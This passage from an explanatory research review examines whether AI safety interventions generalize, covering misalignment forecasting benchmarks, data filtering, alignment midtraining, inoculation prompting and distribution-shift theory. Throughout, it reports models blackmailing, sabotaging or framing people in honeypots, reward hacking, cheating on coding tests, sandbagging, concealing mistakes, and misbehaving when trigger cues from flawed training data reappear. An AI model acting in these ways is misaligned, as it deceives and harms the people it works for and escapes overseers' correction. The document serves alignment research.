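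- Coherence *c* is how consistently the data pushes toward this failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report to give a score.
- Breadth *m* is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failure modes.
- Prior tendency *b* is how often the original model already picks the misaligned option.

Breadth is there because data that strongly encourages one fault often brings out others. It has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerge. The forecaster measures each signal in standard deviations from its average and combines them by logistic regression:

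*z* = −1.97 + 0.96*r* − 0.50*c* + 2.40*m* − 0.19*b*

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. Coherence and breadth are almost the same measurement (their correlation is 0.97), so their separate weights mean little, and the negative weight on coherence does not mean that targeted data is safer. Removing coherence leaves the accuracy unchanged.

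The table compares the forecasters by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model, Inkling, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| The base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models, also given results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals with logistic regression | 0.801 |

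The four-signal forecaster also has a Brier score of 0.134, about 23% lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. Its balanced accuracy is 69.7%, so it would be wrong about three times in ten on a set where half the cases are failures. Its performance varies with the test set, with AUROC ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 across 200 random splits of the models and datasets.

Models did slightly worse than guessing when they forecast how training would change them, so they showed no useful insight into those changes. But these models were also weaker than most of the other forecasters, and Chen and colleagues point out that the models may be bad at forecasting in general.

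The base rate alone beats every frontier model that had only a prompt, because some failures emerge much more often than others, whatever the data. But it is little help to a developer who is worried about one failure and has to choose between datasets, since the base rate for that failure is the same for every dataset. Within a single failure mode, its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster reaches 0.79. Reading the data is therefore useful, though the forecaster mostly measures how hazardous a dataset is and does little to predict how one model will differ from another.

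### What the benchmark leaves untested

The benchmark uses the same 16 failure modes in training and testing, so it does not test forecasts about new behaviors. A developer who wants to forecast whether a model will hide its mistakes in a long agent task would have no base rate for that behavior, although two of the 16 failure modes, deception and concealing uncertainty, are related to it.

Chen and colleagues' ablations suggest how much this would matter. Without the base rate, the forecaster's AUROC drops from 0.797 to 0.655, about the same as the best prompted frontier model. (The starting figure is 0.797 rather than 0.801 because the researchers fitted these versions on less data.) The forecaster might still rank datasets fairly well for a new failure, since the base rate doesn't affect that ranking. But it learned its weights from the same 16 failures, and nobody has checked whether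 those weights work for a different one. Chen and colleagues propose withholding some failure modes in future work.

The outcome is also a choice among written answers rather than an action. A model that picks the honest option may still hide a mistake when it writes a report.

### Using forecasts to filter the data

A good forecast should help a developer remove the training examples that would cause the predicted failures. Chen and colleagues built a program that forecasts each failure mode, has a language model delete examples that show the likely failures, and repeats both steps until no forecast is above its normal level.

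The forecasts helped the language model recognize faulty examples. In a mixture of harmless, sycophantic and sandbagging examples, a classifier found 2% of the sandbagging ones without forecasts and 21% with them. Part of the gap came from the wording of the prompt, since the classifier found 9% without forecasts when the prompt was more neutral.

The researchers then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, fine-tuned models on the rest, and measured how much misalignment increased on the multiple-choice tests. Filtering with forecasts removed 244 conversations and led to the smallest increase, or tied for it, on all four models. To check whether the choice of conversations mattered, they also removed 244 at random. The table shows the average increase in misaligned answers, in percentage points, for the three models with a complete comparison and a measurable effect.

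| Model | No filtering | Filtered with forecasts | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than filtering with forecasts. Only the improvement on Qwen3.5-4B is clearly large enough to matter, partly because UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove. When the researchers made sycophantic examples 10% of the data, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

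Behavioral audits did not confirm the benefit. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with the model being tested and a judge scores how concerning the tested model's behavior is from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82. It averaged 2.95 after fine-tuning on unfiltered data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on data filtered with forecasts. The 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned versions is too small to distinguish from chance, and in shorter audits the filtered version did no better than the unfiltered one. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, so its success on more multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that it can predict behavior in conversations.

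### Predicting one subject from another

If a forecast is too uncertain, the developer can train the model, test it on one subject and estimate the result on others. This is no longer a forecast made before training, but it still saves part of the testing. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. They then compared *p*_in, the rate of the behavior on the training subject, with *p*_out, its rate on another subject. The two rates roughly follow

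Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, a rate of 84% on medical questions would imply about 69% on home repairs.

For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line fitted all the models with an *R*² of at least 0.9. Predicting a model that was not used to fit the line was harder, with a median *R*² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. For example, when unsafe training on extreme sports carried over to medical questions, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 and the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66, so a line fitted to the others would have been badly wrong for it.

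Common settings such as weight decay and update size barely changed the slope, but restricting training to a few layers did change it for unsafe advice. Updates to the last three layers usually spread less than updates to the first three. A developer who fits the line on ordinary fine-tuning runs therefore can't rely on it after training only part of a model.

This approach suits predictions about a familiar behavior in a new subject. Sycophancy rates were nearly equal across subjects, so a developer who has induced sycophancy in legal advice should expect about as much of it in financial advice. Those rates don't show whether removing sycophancy in one subject would remove it equally in others. The approach also can't predict concealment from sycophancy, because fitting the line requires earlier models tested for both behaviors.

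### Teaching models to forecast experiments

Self-forecasts failed in AlignmentForecastBench, but models may still be able to learn to make them. Researchers have tried training a model to predict its own generalization. They first fine-tuned copies of the model on slightly harmful advice in one field, such as careers, and recorded the copies' answers in another field, such as finance. They then trained the original model to give those answers when its prompt contained examples from the first field. They hoped it would learn to behave as if it had already been fine-tuned on those examples.

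This training worked for a model with 4 billion parameters but failed for one with 0.5 billion. On fields absent from the training, the larger model's predictions were closer to the real rates of misbehavior than those of the untrained model or of simple averages over past results. The researchers also wanted to test it on surprising effects, where prediction is most valuable, but they could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so all their successful tests concern changes that a person could probably have guessed.

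Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, studied forecasts of AI research results in general. They gave models descriptions of two methods, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons and given a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and the other models scored about 50%, though an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two methods appeared in the opposite order.

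On 45 pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The expert score still gives developers reason to doubt their own judgment, since most of these experts had published on the topic. The system was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in any paper. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at such comparisons.

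Newer models do better without special training. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 could predict how much various changes to training or inference would improve a model's performance. Without past results in the prompt, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains in five research settings. Adding records of earlier experiments from the same setting raised this to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, adding records from the other settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

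One example shows how relying on similar cases can mislead. A simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help a model called Nanochat, because such changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without the records of past experiments. A safety fix could help less than expected for the same reason if the new model's standard training already includes something like it.

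None of this work measures safety outcomes across a range of new behaviors. Wen and colleagues predict which of two methods will perform better, but the better one may still be inadequate. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses features of the dataset and a short trial run to forecast task performance after a full fine-tuning run. The most useful lesson for safety may be that a developer who keeps the results of every past intervention, including failures, would give a forecaster data to learn from.

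### Forecasting whether a remedy will spread

No public benchmark appears to score predictions of whether a safety intervention will work on new behaviors. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests how training a model on one good value changes its commitment to others. The developer's problem is similar, because training on honest feedback is meant to strengthen one value, and the developer hopes that openness about mistakes will follow.

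Liu and colleagues took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, by two methods: fine-tuning on good answers, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. They then tested each model on all 66 values with 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. If *a* is how well the model upheld a value before training and *a*′ is how well it did so afterwards, the effect is

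*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

so 0.5 means that training closed half the remaining gap, and −1 means that the model no longer upholds the value at all.

The predictors measure how similar two values are. The simplest compares their written descriptions and had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Comparing examples of answers that uphold or violate each value worked considerably better. The best methods, which include persona vectors, use the model's activations on such examples and reached 0.45. The base model generates the examples, so the developer does not have to write them.

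The result for descriptions is discouraging because the easiest forecast would use descriptions alone. However, Liu and colleagues tested only how similar two descriptions were, which is a crude way to use them. They did not ask a language model to read both and reason about the likely effect.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than the reverse. But Liu and colleagues estimate that the best possible symmetrical measure could reach 0.89, so most of the gap has other causes. They report no cut-off or error rate, so a developer can't tell how often training fails to improve a value that looks similar.

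The similarities change little between models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values afterwards (correlation 0.43). Similarity between descriptions did not predict this.

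Before training the assistant that hides its mistakes, the developer could compare the persona vectors for honest feedback and for admitting errors. If several training sets were available, the developer could reasonably use this comparison to decide which to try first. It would not show that the assistant will stop hiding its mistakes, because Liu and colleagues scored choices in written dilemmas and did not test agents that had made real mistakes.

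## Whether safety training reaches behaviors it never demonstrated

Safety training can demonstrate only some of the behaviors a developer wants. Several research groups have tested how far its effects generalize by training models on some behaviors and measuring others. They did not score predictions made in advance, but their experiments differ in ways that a developer could check before training.

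Researchers usually call the behaviors they measure "held out", a term that can mean several things. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) distinguishes tests with new scenarios, a new subject or a new format, such as an agent task instead of a chat. All of its held-out tests involve the same mechanism as the training, because one fault can have several causes and a fix for one may not help with another. Success on these tests is weak evidence about concealment, which may not share a mechanism with flattery.

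### Rewarding good behavior in one subject

The broadest favorable result comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. They chose 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote conversations in which these traits are hard to uphold, along with criteria for grading each answer.

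In the narrowest experiment, 5% of the training consisted of such conversations about health, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received only ordinary data and the same amount of computation. The health-trained model scored higher on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points. The table shows four of these tests, where the best possible score is 1.

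| Test | Ordinary training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference is not statistically significant. Of the 19 tests, 14 improved significantly and one got significantly worse, so a developer who had predicted a significant improvement every time would have been wrong 26% of the time. In a larger experiment with conversations from twelve subjects, 30 of 53 tests improved significantly and three got significantly worse, so the same prediction would have been wrong 43% of the time. An improvement may also be too small to make a model safe, since a model that scores 0.400 on the impossible coding tasks still cheats a lot.

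Two checks make the result more convincing. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the twelve-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait rewards. They also checked whether the trait-trained model scored higher only because it refused more often. Its refusal rate on the alignment tests had risen from 13.2% to 23.9%, but scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests when they compared only questions that neither model refused.

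The health experiment tested transfer to new subjects more than transfer to new behaviors. Honesty was one of the rewarded traits, so a model that deceives less outside health is probably applying a trait it was trained on to a new subject. Cheating on code, which also fell, is further from the training. The most relevant test for concealed mistakes is one of deceptive tool use. Results on it improved in the twelve-subject experiment, although the added conversations did not train good behavior during tool use. But refusals on that test also rose by 16 points, which may explain some of the improvement, since an agent that declines a task has no mistakes to conceal.

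The twelve-subject model improved by an average of 3.6 points on 16 tests built from real user traffic, compared with 9.1 points across all 53 tests. Benchmark gains may therefore overstate the effect in deployment.

Other training also improved behavior it had not covered. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on answers that follow a written constitution made a model significantly safer on categories of harm left out of the training data. The starting model had been trained only to be helpful, which left plenty of room for improvement. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately underperforming. On 26 tests outside the training distribution, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, although part of the drop may have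 occurred because the model recognized that it was being tested. Because the rules covered covert action in general, these tests mostly measured whether the model would follow the rules in new situations.

A developer can also try to prevent a fault from spreading. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method that removes the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used a similar projection, but on a model that was already misaligned. Removing the directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers tenfold without harming performance on the training task, and it needed no examples of good behavior on other questions. But someone has to identify the unwanted concepts first, which requires some idea of what might go wrong.

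Training on good values can also have unwanted effects. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which training for warmth and empathy made models more sycophantic and less accurate, and another in which training on a variety of good values made them more sycophantic. A developer who trains a model to be kind to users could therefore partly undo an intervention that reduces sycophancy.

### When closer examples teach less

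Training does not always work better when the examples resemble the test, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

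Training on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well reduced the rate only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers in which the assistant also explained its values, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on only 3 million tokens of a very different kind of data matched that last result. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in an ordinary chat, without using tools or facing any temptation itself. This training also produced the best overall result on a separate set of automated audits, whereas training on imitation honeypots did not reduce misbehavior on audits outside its own distribution. A developer who had trained on the imitation honeypots and checked only the honeypot score would have greatly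 overestimated how well the training worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar gap. Training on imitation honeypots brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the subject of the conversations. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Li and colleagues' distance measure would barely change, because it compares the training prompts with the test prompts, and the rewriting altered only the answers. The measure would have to take the answers into account to predict how far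 a safety intervention's effect spreads.

### Rules that appear only in documents

Developers can describe far more rules than they can demonstrate, and alignment midtraining tries to take advantage of this. Between a model's general training and the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant, the developer trains it on many documents about how an AI should behave. The developer hopes that later examples of a few rules will lead the model to follow all the others.

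*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A seven-clause charter determines which crew gets each voyage, based on factors such as skill, recent workload and time since the last job, but never on price. Because the world is fictional, the models could not have learned the charter anywhere else.

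The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about the whole charter. After some general instruction training, they fine-tuned the models on assignments that demonstrated five of the clauses. The other two appeared only in the documents. The researchers also trained control models on unrelated documents and gave them the same fine-tuning. All the models, including the controls, fully learned the five demonstrated clauses. The table shows how often they followed the other two.

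| Model | Unrelated documents | Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but even the better model failed to follow the held-out clauses almost half the time. Testing only the five demonstrated clauses would not have revealed this. The documents included worked examples of AIs following the two held-out clauses, and when Baines and colleagues replaced those examples with plain descriptions, the documents helped both models less. In a second experiment, on an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on four rules made models less likely to follow four others that they had only read about.

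Anthropic reports more success with documents about a model's specification, the text that sets out how the model should behave. Training on these documents before fine-tuning reduced misbehavior in agent scenarios outside the fine-tuning data, and the combination beat fine-tuning alone at every size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The difference from Baines and colleagues' result may be due to the rules tested. A model can't infer an arbitrary clause about crew assignments from the other clauses, but its general training already covers people's disapproval of blackmail.

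That explanation does not cover every failure. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but given no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. On most chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same, and on one of them the version with the bad examples did better. On agent tests, including some from Schoen and colleagues' suite, the average scores of all three versions were statistically indistinguishable. Scores on the questions closest to the training therefore predicted the agent results poorly.

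### Later training that pulls the other way

Training that follows a safety intervention can undo it. After GLM-4.5-Air had been trained on the charter documents, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When they tested it on assignments where the two differed, the model still followed the charter 90% of the time.

Next, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. Charter-following fell to 13%. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and this fell to 46% when 2% of the examples showed the clerk following the charter.

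These results are less surprising than they seem from the percentages alone, because the other 98% of the examples were consistent with both motives. Only the 164 showed what to do when the charter and profit conflict. Real training data can have the same structure. Most examples of an agent finishing a task don't show whether it should admit a mistake, so a few in which a confident but false report earns a high score could have a large influence.

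With or without the conflicting examples, the model knew the charter about equally well and was about equally likely to say that it preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who predicted the model's behavior from its stated values would have missed the change and passed both versions.

The effect also depended on the training method. In another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on them. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason before answering, it often cited the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers tested few model families and ran most conditions only once, so the exact figures could change if the experiments were repeated.

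Safety training can also survive later training with a different aim. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models on agent tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important. The first round of training rewarded safety and the second rewarded helpfulness. If *S* is the safety score after a given course of training, the share of the safety gain that remains is

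persistence = (*S*(safety, then helpfulness) − *S*(helpfulness only)) / (*S*(safety only) − *S*(helpfulness only))

This came to 84% on tasks that Plaut had left out of the training. The scores for safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated in the training data, so the second round rarely taught the models to be unsafe. That may explain the contrast with Baines and colleagues, whose 164 examples directly opposed the charter. Across Plaut's different courses of training, though, the safer models were consistently less helpful.

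In a more hostile second round, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The score on their general misalignment test fell by 0.36 in a model that had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, but by only 0.08 in the one trained with reinforcement learning on good traits. The extra resistance may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits.

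### Faults that return in familiar contexts

A remedy for misalignment can work on every standard test question and still fail when a prompt resembles the training data that caused the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) named this failure in the title of their paper, *Conditional misalignment*. They applied common remedies for emergent misalignment, then asked the models the usual test questions with and without a cue from the flawed training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

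| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute the insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilute the insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 good chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have the user request insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue in the last row was a note that the question was for a class. Diluting the flawed data mostly hid the misbehavior, while training on good chats afterwards removed nearly all of it, at least for the cue the researchers tried. This difference was almost undetectable on the standard questions.

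The cues that trigger misaligned answers can be hard to guess. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Someone who had read the training data might think to test a fishing prompt, but would have no reason to otherwise.

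After inoculation prompting, even an instruction against an unwanted behavior can cue it. The developer trains the model on flawed examples with an added instruction that makes the fault seem acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues applied this method to data that teaches GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's identity when a prompt asks for a certain format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to such prompts. With it, the rate was 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

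Some training choices reduce the problem. GPT-4.1 was inoculated while training on a different dataset, which contained obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when it saw the inoculation instruction again. Training it on its own wrong answers instead of another model's cut this to 11.6%. Anthropic's production training also uses the model's own outputs and includes its reasoning, which may partly explain why inoculation has worked better there.

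*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid accidental cues by using an invented token with no prior meaning. The researchers first trained a model on documents explaining that AIs misbehave only when this token is present, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. The rate of other kinds of misbehavior was also lower, at 17% compared with 41%.

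Documents about deceptive AIs or malicious users also reduced risky advice, which was not their focus, so the effect spread to a related behavior. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters from the same family, so success at one size was a poor predictor of success at the others. Prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning data also brought some misbehavior back.

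### From chat training to agent tasks

The gap between chat and agent work affects training as well as steering. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to reward hack, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. The models had also become misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agent tests.

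Plaut tested 19 open models and found a related gap. Their developers had already given them safety training, but all 19 scored poorly on safety as agents. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed to act safely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that training a model on simple descriptions of situations has the same weakness as testing it on them, which is that the descriptions differ too much from what an agent faces. They regard their case as preliminary. A short question states the relevant facts and offers a few answers. An agent has to find those facts among emails, files and tool outputs, and it can choose from many more actions, each of which changes what it sees next. The software around the agent's model also organizes its reasoning differently.

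Kutasov and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which they blame for much of the misbehavior in honeypots. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training made honeypot scores improve faster, even though the tasks never required the tools. But training on their advice conversations, which included no tools, also fixed agent behavior. So a difference in format is a reason to doubt that training will carry over, but doesn't prove that it won't.

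### What a developer could check before training

The table compares the main experiments by how much the test differed from the training, whether the training included demonstrations, and whether any other training conflicted with the lesson.

| Experiment | Distance of the test | Demonstrations | Conflicting training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health only | New subjects and formats | Of the traits, in health | None known | 17 of 19 tests improved |
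| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | From chat to agents | Of advice, not of resisting temptation | None known | Misbehavior fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Baines and colleagues, held-out clauses | Same task, new rules | Only in documents | None | Rule-following rose to 53% and 37% |
| Baines and colleagues, 2% conflict | Same task, new conflicts | Only in documents | Yes | Rule-following fell from 90% to 13% |
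| Plaut | New tasks, same benchmark | Yes | Different aim, little direct conflict | 84% of the safety gain remained |
| Dubiński and colleagues, dilution | Prompts resembling the flawed data | Only of ordinary good behavior | Yes, in the same dataset | 22–31% misaligned with a cue |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | From chat to agents | In chat | Earlier reward hacking | Up to 70% of misalignment remained |

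Distance from the training data does not by itself separate the successes from the failures. The advice training and MacDiarmid and colleagues' safety training both had to carry over from chat to agents, with opposite results. The experiments also differ in model, method and measure, so the table can suggest predictors but can't give their error rates.

A developer can measure some kinds of distance in advance. They can easily check whether the training data matches the planned use in format, and whether it includes tools, long tasks and the intended subjects. To measure distance between values, Liu and colleagues used persona vectors to sort 266 values into four groups, which matched the side effects of training better than two existing classifications did. But neither the data check nor the value groups would have identified the rewriting step that made the advice data work.

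Demonstrations are easier to check, because the developer can search the training data for examples of the target behavior, such as an agent admitting that it skipped a file. If there are none, Baines and colleagues' results suggest that a written rule may not be enough. Finding some is a better sign, but Kutasov and colleagues' first 10,000 transcripts demonstrated almost exactly the right behavior and had little effect.

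Conflicting examples are probably the most useful warning sign, and the hardest to find. If 2% of a dataset conflicts with the intended lesson, a random sample of 150 examples has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, but the reader still has to recognize it. In the shipping example, that means calculating which crew the charter requires and noticing that the clerk chose a cheaper one. To find a false report by an agent, the reader would have to compare the report with everything the agent did. The search also requires access to all later training data, including data from other teams and from customers who fine-tune the model themselves.

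The developer with the flattery fix can do all of this before training. The thousand conversations about honest feedback contain no tools and no mistakes by the assistant, so concealing a mistake is far from the training examples and not demonstrated in them. Later training may also conflict with the lesson if it rewards agents for reporting that a task is complete. The fix may still work, since the advice conversations succeeded without tools or direct demonstrations, but these concerns are a reason to include agent tasks with real mistakes among the first direct tests.

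## Why predictions fail on unfamiliar behaviors

Methods for predicting an intervention's effects tend to do well on cases that resemble the data used to develop them and worse on others. Four explanations for this come from statistics, causal inference and medicine. Most of the evidence is from image classifiers and drug trials, so it shows how predictions about safety interventions can go wrong but not how often they do.

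### The same data can fit opposite outcomes

Suppose the developer with the flattery fix has also graded 100 chat answers that the assistant gave, with the fix applied, after making a mistake:

| Wording | Admits the mistake | Hides the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 30 | 10 |
| Hedged | 60 | 0 |

The developer then runs the assistant as an agent and collects 100 reports on tasks where it is sure to make a mistake. Eighty are confident and 20 are hedged, but nobody has checked them against what the agent did.

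If a confident report is as likely to hide a mistake as a confident chat answer, then 20 of the 80 confident reports hide one. But the agent's wording habits may instead have stayed the same as in chat, so that it sounds confident in every report that hides a mistake and in a third of those that admit one. In that case, 70 reports hide a mistake. Both answers fit all the data. If the agent hid 45 mistakes per 100 reports without the fix, the fix either more than halved concealment or made it much worse.

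Statisticians call these two possibilities covariate shift and label shift. Suppose a researcher has complete knowledge of the old data, including the correct labels, and knows everything about the new data that can be observed without grading. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the researcher can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption fixes how the correct labels there depend on what can be observed.

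If two versions of that dependence remain possible, some classifier's accuracy differs between them, and nothing in the data shows which version is true. In the example, a classifier that labels every report honest would be 80% accurate under one version and 30% under the other. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change. A developer who makes a prediction before running the agent knows even less, because there are no ungraded reports to look at.

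*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can behave identically in an alignment evaluation but differ outside it, and that more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a minimum error when a condition is rare in tests but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car.

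### When accuracy carries over

Garg and colleagues' result rules out a method that always works, but real changes are not arbitrary, and some regularities hold widely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared their accuracy on familiar and changed data. They converted the accuracies to positions on the normal curve, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for sycophancy rates, and plotted one against the other. The models often fell almost perfectly on a straight line. *R*² was above 0.99 for several alternative versions of a standard photo dataset and 0.98 for satellite images from later years.

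A simple model can explain the line. In this model, the data have *d* dimensions, the change has a random direction unrelated to anything the classifiers learned, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*. The line can fail to hold if someone who knows the models chooses the change, as a person writing a jailbreak might, or if the pattern of random variation changes. Adding ordinary random noise to photos gave an *R*² of only 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photos gave 0.93.

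Accuracy on familiar data also failed to predict accuracy on new data when models had to detect tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new slides. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that better accuracy on familiar data can even go with worse accuracy on new data, both on this dataset and on four of five others.

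In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one cause of such reversals. They trained over 400 models on satellite images with many wrong labels and a misleading link between region and label. Among models that had memorized the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on new ones. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, more training data lowered accuracy on new data. Safety training could have the same problem if graders make errors and the good answers share an irrelevant feature, such as an apologetic tone.

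Drawing a line also requires graded results from earlier models on the new data, which don't exist for an untested behavior. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial solution. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line, and when the line for accuracy is weak, so is the line for agreement. Measuring agreement doesn't require grading, so researchers can use it to tell when not to rely on the line.

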